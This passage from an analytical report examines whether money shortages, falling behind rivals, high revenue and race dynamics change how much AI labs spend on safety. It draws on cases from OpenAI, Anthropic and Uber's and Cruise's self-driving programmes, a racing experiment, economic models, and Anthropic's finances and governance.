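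| Microsoft, 2022–23 | Time | Team cut from about 30 to 7, then closed; most earlier members moved to other jobs | 10,000 jobs cut | Work moved to product teams |
| Outside researchers after FTX, 2022–23 | Cash | Promised grants unpaid; another fund became stricter | The Future Fund's other causes lost money too | More applicants |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly cash, though OpenAI disputes it | Safety placed under research; Preparedness work divided, by the Financial Times' account | No figures for other teams | Share sale; Hugging Face attack |
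| Anthropic, 2026 | Chips | About 6% of research computing in one week; no earlier figure | Customers wanted more computing than it could supply | Rapid growth in total computing |

These cases give little support to the claim that labs cut safety when they run out of money. Money was clearly short only at Twitter, if Musk's figure is right, and among the researchers who depended on FTX. Superalignment and Microsoft's team were at companies with plenty of money, but lost out to work that managers considered more urgent.

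The record also overrepresents bad news, because a safety team that keeps its budget through a hard year seldom makes headlines. Suppose 40 companies run short and 10 of them close a safety team. If journalists report eight of the closures but only one of the 30 surviving teams, eight of the nine known cases will be closures, although only a quarter of the companies closed a team.

Companies also lose safety and ethics staff when they aren't short of money or computing power. Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a paper critical of large language models, and several leaders of the department left in the uproar that followed. To measure the effect of a shortage, researchers would need to know how often companies close safety and ethics teams in ordinary years.

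Companies seem to have cut work with distant or hidden benefits the most. OpenAI ended a programme on future AI systems but promised more testing of the models it was building. Twitter closed its algorithm ethics team but kept most of its moderators, whose absence users would soon have noticed. This fits the earlier suggestion that a lab short of money will first cut the research that outsiders can't check. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and Meta's closure of Probability suggests that slow research of any kind is at risk.

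### Data that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be each lab's quarterly safety share before and after a shortage, along with the absolute amount of computing. Staff figures would have to track people who changed teams, so that a reorganisation did not look like a cut. Labs would also need to report other long-term research separately, because a lab that halved the chips for both safety and other long-term research would have become less patient without singling out safety.

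A delayed data centre would make a good test, because builders and power companies often cause such delays for reasons unrelated to the lab's views on safety. Suppose one lab's data centre opens six months late while a rival's opens on time. If the safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent at the first lab and rises from 5 to 5.5 percent at the second, the difference-in-differences method would attribute a drop of 2.5 percentage points to the delay. Researchers would need several such delays, because there are few frontier labs and a single pair could differ for many other reasons.

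OpenAI may already have some of the necessary records. It set computing budgets every quarter and its researchers asked for more in between, so it could count how many of each team's requests it approved in 2023 and 2024. Those counts would show whether Superalignment fared worse than the product teams or whether everyone at OpenAI was short of chips.

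## What happens when AI progress disappoints or a lab falls behind?

If AI progress disappoints across the whole industry, labs would have less money for safety, but more dangerous models would also arrive more slowly. A lab that falls behind while its rivals advance doesn't benefit from such a slowdown. The nearest precedents come from self-driving cars, where Uber dropped safety precautions while it trailed its competitors.

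As of December 2026, AI progress has exceeded most forecasts, so an industry-wide disappointment is hypothetical. Individual labs often fall behind, sometimes for only a few months.

### From weak results to a smaller safety budget

If new models improved less than investors expected, or customers paid less for them, the labs would be worth less, and their owners would have to give up a larger share to raise the same amount. For example, if a lab worth $450 billion raises $50 billion by selling new shares, the new investors get 10 percent of the company. If the lab's value first falls by 80 percent, to $90 billion, they get 36 percent for the same $50 billion. The existing owners may then prefer to raise less and cut spending.

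Long-term contracts for computing power would make most of the spending hard to cut. The figures below are invented.

| US$ billion | Plan | After a disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 25 |
| New investment | 20 | 12 |
| Computing power already promised | 35 | 35 |
| Left for staff and everything else | 15 | 2 |

The lab's money falls by 26 percent, but the money it can still choose how to spend falls by 87 percent. It could try to renegotiate its contracts, borrow or lay off staff. It would probably protect sales, which bring in cash soonest, and some capability research, which might win back investors. Safety research doesn't bring in cash or win back investors quickly unless customers ask for it.

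After a disappointment, a lab might cut computing power for safety less than safety staff. It may have chips that it can't sell and must pay for anyway, so using them for safety costs almost nothing extra. The safety share of its computing could then rise even as it lays off safety researchers. This prediction is based on how chip contracts work, and it fails if the lab can rent its spare chips to someone else.

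### How slower progress could make AI safer

Slower progress gives safety researchers more time. If a team needs a year to develop a test for a dangerous ability, and a new generation of models arrives every six months, two generations will come out before the test is ready. If a new generation arrives every 18 months, the test will be ready before the next one. A lab also loses less by delaying a release when its rivals have nothing new to offer. Each new model adds less danger if it is only slightly more capable than the last.

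These benefits reduce risk by different amounts, because a lab may respond by spending less on safety. The table applies the earlier decision rule, in which a lab weighs the cost of safety spending against its own expected loss from an accident. The first row repeats the earlier example of capability disappointment, and the others change one input at a time.

| Case | Safety spending | Probability of an accident that remains |
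|---|---|---|
| Capability disappointment | about $35 million | 5% |
| A close rival makes delay costly (d = 1) | about $14 million | 7.5% |
| New models are half as dangerous | none | 5% |
| New models are a fifth as dangerous | none | 2% |
| Safety work is twice as effective | about $35 million | 2.5% |

In this example, halving the danger of new models doesn't lower the risk, because the lab stops spending on safety. The risk falls only if the models become even less dangerous, since the lab then has no safety spending left to cut. More effective safety work halves the risk without extra spending. A disappointment would therefore help most if researchers kept their jobs and used the extra time.

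A slump in AI progress might not last, and a lab that dismissed its safety researchers during the slump would have to rebuild the team if progress sped up again. Meanwhile, a lab desperate for revenue might sell its existing models to customers it would once have turned away.

### Earlier slumps in AI funding

AI has been through two long funding slumps. In the 1970s, the British government cut its support for most AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the US Defense Department also reduced its funding. In the late 1980s, the market collapsed for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and the special computers that ran them. Money for AI can therefore disappear for years, but we can learn almost nothing from these slumps about safety budgets, because hardly anyone was paid to work on AI safety at the time.

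Self-driving cars are a better comparison, since their developers spent billions of dollars on a technology that could kill people. By late 2022, hopes of an early launch had faded across the industry. Fortune (2022) reports that shares in some leading companies, such as Aurora, had lost about 80 percent of their value that year. Intel took its self-driving business, Mobileye, public at less than half the $50 billion valuation it had reportedly hoped for.

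Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, went from disappointment to lost funding within months. It began a driverless taxi service in Miami and Austin in May 2022 and laid off about 150 of its more than 1,700 workers in July, according to Smart Cities Dive. In October, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Argo couldn't find other investors, although it had been considering a share sale 18 months earlier.

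Argo had a reputation for caution. According to Guidehouse Insights, it kept at least two operators in every test car, and EV Pulse reports that it voluntarily hired an outside firm to audit its road testing. Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign* (2022) asks whether the remaining companies could afford to put safety first. Argo is only one company, and its backers gave commercial reasons for leaving, so its closure isn't evidence that caution caused it to fail. But it shows that a slump can reduce safety work by closing a careful company, as well as by shrinking budgets at those that survive.

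### Uber's test cars before the 2018 crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found several weaknesses in how Uber ran its tests. They appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

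- Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety.
- In September and October 2017, it went from two operators in each test car to one. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person.
- Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.
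- Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year, although it seldom checked.

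Uber was well behind its rivals. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* cites a New York Times report that Uber's cars had trouble reaching a goal of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported more than 5,500 miles between interventions in California in 2017, and General Motors reported more than 1,200. Differences in the roads driven, and possibly in how companies count interventions, are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

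Uber was also trying to launch a taxi service as quickly as possible when it moved to one operator per car, and its new chief executive had considered closing the unit. Uber's test cars had driven a total of one million miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the crash. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator might stop paying attention. Fortune (2018) reported that, days before the crash, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations told senior managers in an email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

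This evidence doesn't prove that falling behind caused the cuts. Uber says the second operator was there to record the car's performance, not to keep it safe, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention money or rivals. Uber as a whole was also losing very large sums, and *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) notes that many observers thought the company's future depended on replacing its drivers. Both a shortage of money and a lost lead would have pushed Uber to move faster.

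Uber's changes after the crash are more telling, because they show that it could have tested more safely all along but hadn't been willing to lose the time. It had switched off Volvo's braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved both problems with Volvo's help. It had also restored the second operator and set up a separate safety department.

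### Cruise before and after its accident

Cruise, the self-driving company controlled by General Motors, took similar risks from a stronger position. In February 2022, it became the first company to charge for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco. People who attended management meetings told Welch (2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*) that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to establish the service across the country before Waymo did. After several incidents, staff debated running fewer cars in parts of the city, but Vogt dismissed the concerns.

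Whether Cruise was ahead or behind depends on the measure. It launched first, but a former employee said staff felt that General Motors was watching them and that Waymo was better (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*). Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, while others thought it had expanded too early.

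In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, partly because it believed that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to mislead them, according to the company's summary.

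Cruise then had much less money, but its safety staff gained power. General Motors cut Cruise's yearly budget by $1 billion, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its employees. Cruise also hired a chief safety officer who could veto any step in returning cars to the road, even with human drivers. It had to regain regulators' trust before it could earn anything. A company that runs short of money because of an accident therefore has a reason to protect safety that a company with disappointing technology lacks.

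Cruise's new managers said they were in no rush, but The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) warned that the slower pace could leave Cruise far behind Waymo. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM blamed the time and money the business would need and an increasingly competitive market.

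### An experiment on falling behind

Companies that fall behind differ from leaders in many ways, so an experiment can help isolate the effect of being behind. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company to develop a technology.

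In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each immediately earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

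Only the winner risked losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

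The other player's behaviour had the clearest effect. In the most detailed version of the analysis, a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65 percent chance if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is much weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with a rise in the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 57 percent. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate went in the opposite direction: those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after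 their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely.

The rules of the game encouraged risk-taking too. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once could win a nine-round race by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the riskiest group. Real races are rarely decided by such a small margin. A setback also hurt only the player, whereas much of the harm from an AI model would fall on others. Because every player had a rival, the experiment couldn't show how people would behave without one.

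### When a lab is too far behind to race

In some models of AI races, a competitor that is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. The preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two competitors that each trade safety against performance. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both may cut corners on safety to win if they learn that they are close.

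Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, and cutting tests short adds $3 billion to a lab's expected losses from accidents. A lab two months behind might raise its chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent by testing less. That is worth $10 billion, so it cuts the tests short. A lab two years behind might raise its chance from 1 to 2 percent, which is worth only $1 billion, so it runs the tests in full.

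But a lab that is far behind may also have less to lose, like the firms near failure discussed earlier. If it is almost worthless, the same accident might cost it $0.5 billion instead of $3 billion, and it would cut the tests after all. Its decision therefore depends largely on whether it has another business to protect. General Motors did, and it closed Cruise's taxi business instead of gambling on catching up. A start-up with a single product might take that gamble.

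A lab's existing models can still cause harm after it gives up the race. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the overall risk depends more on the loser's safety, partly because less capable competitors cut more corners.

### What labs have done after losing ground

Google and OpenAI have each declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over the other's progress. Google did so in late 2022, after ChatGPT appeared to threaten its search business, and OpenAI did so in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Fortune (2025) reports. Google was behind in 2022 because it had no rival chatbot on the market, and OpenAI was behind in 2025 because Gemini 3 had passed its model on industry tests, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google's AI competition*.

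Google's response affected safety more directly. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that the company planned to accept more risk when releasing AI products and to speed up its reviews of whether those products treat people fairly. This matches the prediction that a lab close behind a rival will cut corners, though plans for faster reviews don't show how much checking Google dropped.

OpenAI instead gave up income when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI had been counting on some of these projects to help it break even by 2030, according to a later article in Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also describes delays to new products but mentions no change to safety work, so the episode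 is weak evidence on whether labs cut safety work when they fall behind.

The timing of safety documents is another test. When labs release a major model, they usually publish a model card or system card that describes its risks and the tests it went through. If falling behind made labs careless, late cards should come mainly from labs that were behind.

| Release | Safety document | Was the lab behind? |
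|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About three weeks later | No; it led a popular ranking based on users' votes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model | Yes in coding, where Google and Anthropic scored higher |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | The following month | No; it led on several reasoning tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Same day | Yes, by OpenAI's own "code red" |

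These releases don't fit that pattern. Google and xAI published late for models at or near the front, while OpenAI published on time during its emergency. A lab with a new lead may hurry to use it before rivals catch up. A lab's position before a release may also matter more than its position afterwards, since Google and xAI had both been trying to catch OpenAI.

Four releases are too few to settle the matter, and a document's publication date is a poor measure of how much testing a lab did before release. Google described its March release as experimental, and it might have finished most of its tests before then and written them up in April. A lab could also test a model for only a week and still publish a long document on the day of release.

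## Do AI labs with high revenue invest more in safety?

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. The company has published only one estimate of the share of its resources that goes to safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety work grew as fast. High revenue gives a lab a reason to invest in the kinds of safety its customers pay for, and enough money to delay a risky release. Whether the lab uses that money to protect people who aren't its customers depends on its competitors and on who controls the lab.

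### Does Anthropic earn capability rents?

Capability rents are above-normal profits that last after rivals release their next models. Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed available for testing whether a lab earns them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's November 2, 2026 amendment to its share filing, which added third-quarter figures. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

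| 2026, US$ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Operating profit | −1,667 | 974 | −567 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without share-based pay and the charitable charges, its margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

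The company's net loss for the nine months was much larger, at $104 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Investors can exchange these agreements for shares, so the recorded cost rises when the company becomes more valuable. The adjustment did not use any cash that could have gone to safety.

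Competition already seems to be limiting Anthropic's profits. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's lead is not secure if one good model from a rival can have this effect.

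The cost of developing the next model makes Anthropic's accounts harder to interpret. Gan estimates that Anthropic spent less than $2.5 billion on computing to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of its total computing spending. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so selling access to finished models looks very profitable. But if customers would leave within months once the company stopped improving its models, most of its research spending is a cost of staying in business. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, which would make much of that spending unavoidable.

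Investors expect Anthropic to earn far higher profits than it does now. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. A 10 percent return on that valuation would require profits of about $150 billion a year, but Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was too high given how little anyone knows about what will keep competitors out. Anthropic therefore has plenty of investors' money, but it has not yet shown that it earns lasting rents.

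### What the money could pay for

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) announced that in November it raised, before fees, another $91.6 billion from its share offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to chip and cloud companies. These total about $264 billion.

Anthropic's commitments are larger, at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only about $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, and some of the rest may never fall due. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026), from an investment firm's newsletter, puts the part that Anthropic can cancel or that depends on unmet conditions at about $214 billion. Anthropic has no financing constraint at present, but it could develop one if revenue fell well short of plan for several years.

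A useful test is whether a lab could afford to delay a launch. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate, 90 days without any revenue would use up about 7 percent of its $264 billion bank balance. Delaying one new model would cost much less, because Anthropic could keep selling the old ones. The main drawback of waiting would be falling behind rivals, which a large bank balance does not prevent.

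Strong demand also makes computing power for safety more expensive, because Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term capacity than under its multi-year contracts. A lab can therefore have more money for safety while paying more for the computing power it requires.

The decision rule set out earlier predicts that a richer lab will spend only slightly more on safety. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and $1.5 trillion in November. With the invented inputs used earlier, that increase would add only about $22 million to safety spending. Even a lab that became ten times as valuable would less than double its safety spending. If its revenue also grew tenfold, the share of revenue it spends on safety would fall by more than 80 percent.

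This happens because the rule assumes that each extra dollar spent on safety prevents less harm than the one before, and that the models have not become more dangerous. A lab that grows by selling more dangerous models would have reason to spend more on safety, but its owners would still ignore any harm beyond what they could lose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

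### Safety as a selling point

Businesses have reason to want some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, does not want its chatbot to insult customers, invent the terms of a loan or reveal an account balance to a stranger. A lab that prevents these failures can win more business or charge more, and the reward grows with its sales.

Customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt their work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that new models would intervene in medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, might slow or stop legitimate tasks.

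The 85 percent drop in blocked questions does not show whether Anthropic's models became more dangerous. Suppose a safeguard blocked 20 of every 1,000 biology questions, and only two of the 20 were dangerous. A more accurate safeguard could let 17 harmless questions through and still block both dangerous ones. A looser one might also block 17 fewer questions, but let one of the dangerous ones through. Customers would notice the same improvement either way, so commercial pressure alone gives a lab little reason to choose the more accurate safeguard.

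### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses how customers' demand for safety affects what a lab spends. One provider sells access to a language model, and at least two competing companies use it to serve their own customers. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such errors through lost reputation or fines. They and the provider make their decisions in this order:

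1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and takes the later steps into account. An agency's cost for each sale is

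c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive errors are, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly adding data makes errors rarer. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the cost of errors. An agency's own data counts for more than the provider's because it fits the agency's work better.

Competition can push the agencies to spend more on safety than is good for their combined profits. The table applies Tsoy's profit formula to two agencies with similar services. Each can spend $10 million on safety training that lowers its cost per sale from 0.40 to 0.35. All the inputs are invented.

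| Profit after safety spending ($ million) | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| Only A invests | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| Both invest | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Agency A invests in safety because lower costs let it take business from Agency B, which then does better by investing too. Both end up $2 million worse off than if neither had invested, because much of what each gained came from the other. Their customers gain about $14 million from lower prices, so the extra safety benefits the market as a whole even though it reduces the industry's profits.

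The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose it could spend $10 million on safety training that would make its model worth $15 million more to the agencies. It has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees, and it then has to split the gain with the agencies. If it gets half, its fees rise by $7.5 million and it loses $2.5 million, so it does not invest, even though the training would be worth more than it cost.

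In this example, high revenue would help in two ways. A lab with a clear lead can bargain for more of the gain, because its customers cannot buy an equally good model elsewhere. If the provider received four fifths of the gain, its fees would rise by $12 million and the training would pay for itself. A larger market also helps, because the training costs the same however many sales it improves. In a market a third of the size, agency A would gain less than $5 million from its $10 million investment and would not make it.

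Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Everyday errors happen often enough that customers notice them and more training data predictably reduces them. Customers choosing between two AI models have no such experience of catastrophes, and most of the victims would not be parties to the contract. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful, which leaves out the conflict between safety and convenience that customers complain about.

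In Tsoy's model, legal minimum standards raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or to the companies using its product. Strict standards also lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A lab with large profits could stay in the market under stricter standards than a less profitable lab could.

### When a safety position costs business

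Refusing a customer can also be a safety investment, because the lab gives up revenue to prevent harm. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War later declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

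By June, the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that private customers might also delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It adds that its positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company still expects to keep taking public positions.

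The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss over how customers use its models, but it is poor evidence that high revenue made the company willing to do so. The dispute became public in a quarter when Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. Quarterly revenue had more than tripled by the third quarter, so the company could afford the refusal, but its managers could not have known that in February.

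A company that depended on the government for most of its sales would have found the same refusal much harder. High revenue from many customers may therefore protect a lab's independence better than high revenue from a few. But as a lab's business widens, it also gains more customers who want fewer restrictions.

### Do richer labs get better safety grades?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade labs on safety. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems at least as capable as people.

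These grades do not follow wealth. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024 and Google's parent, Alphabet, about $100 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money. Yet Meta did not score near the top, as it should have if access to cash were the main cause of good safety practices. Meta's money comes from advertising, however, so this comparison tests the effect of cash and is only weak evidence about the effect of rents from AI models. Among labs whose revenue comes mainly from their models, OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025 but did not get a better grade.

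Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the grades measure published policies, test results and openness more than spending. A lab could spend heavily on safety in secret and receive a poor grade. The December 2025 grades also came before most of the growth in revenue. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year in July 2026. Changes in grades since December 2025 would be a better test, because they would compare each lab with its own earlier grade.

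Spending itself is even harder to compare. Brookhart and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had put off its share sale until 2027, so OpenAI may not publish accounts as full as Anthropic's for some time. Alphabet and Meta publish accounts, but their AI research is a small part of businesses built on advertising.

### Who controls Anthropic's surplus?

A lab's owners could take any surplus for themselves or spend it all on growth. Anthropic has several rules meant to allow for other aims. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh profit against other considerations, including its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its share filing also divides power between different classes of shares.

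| Who holds the power | What they can do | Financial stake attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board | None |
| The seven founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of other directors | None, though the founders can own ordinary shares |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
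| Most business partners, such as Google and Nvidia | No vote in most matters | Yes |

The case for this arrangement is that it protects managers who want to put safety ahead of profit. At an ordinary listed company, investors who dislike an expensive delay can vote out the directors or sell to a buyer who will replace them. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do this, because the Trust chooses most of the board and the founders hold a majority of the other votes. The chip and cloud companies that paid $26.0 billion for shares in November got no general voting rights. Anthropic says the trustees are independent and have no financial interest in the company, so a fall in the share price should not affect their judgement.

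The rules allow managers to spend the surplus on safety but do not require it. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom in balancing the different interests, as long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance these interests, but members of the public cannot, so someone harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

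Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the Trust's rules. According to Sharma, to sue they need to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Ten percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is about $150 billion, although the cost would depend on how many of its shares carry votes. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but an outsider might want to sue over something they did themselves.

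Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the trustees look like a sound general governance body without a particular focus on AI safety. Employees often own shares, so they might gain financially by voting against an expensive safety measure. But many of them joined the company because they worry about AI, and they know more about its models than any outside investor.

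Managers mostly control ordinary release decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risk as models improve, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival labs' models create much of the risk anyway. Sharma considers these rules real safeguards, but asks who would prevail if managers, directors and trustees disagreed while a delay was costing money.

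Outsiders can learn little from public reporting about whether the arrangement works. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the company describes harms to the public only as possible costs to itself, and that its public benefit reports describe its efforts more than their results. Chakravorti proposes a separate statement of the risks to everyone else. This would show readers the gap between Anthropic's losses from an accident and the harm to society, but would not by itself make the company spend more to close it.

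Public benefit status can also be temporary. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had given up the status by May 2024. Anthropic's additional share classes make it harder for outside investors to force a similar change, though the rules still depend on the people who hold the votes.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26 percent in a new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, which is stricter than requiring them to balance safety against profit.

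The main objection is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company after the reorganisation, so they would have to check their own decisions. The non-profit board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also had the legal power to do so, but could not keep him out once almost all the staff threatened to leave. A formal right to put the mission first may have little effect if the employees and investors the lab depends on can leave.

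The Foundation's financial stake could still help safety work outside OpenAI. The stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation. The Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how much would go to AI safety.

Anthropic's success could also fund outside research. The company recorded a $2.0 billion charge in a single quarter for matching employees' donations, though the charge does not show which causes will benefit. If 5 percent of that sum went to AI safety, it would be $100 million, more than the field's three large funders gave in all of 2024. Researchers funded this way could study risks even when the work would not benefit any lab commercially, but they would still need access to the labs' newest models.

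## How does competition to be first change safety investment?

Two labs with the same amount of money may spend very different amounts on safety if only one of them has a close rival. In the decision rule set out earlier, a large d (how much a lab loses by being delayed) can cancel the effect of wealth. Economists' models of races help explain what makes d large. The models' predictions follow from their assumptions, and few studies have tested such predictions apart from the experiment on falling behind described earlier.

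### Spending a lead on safety

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s, builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

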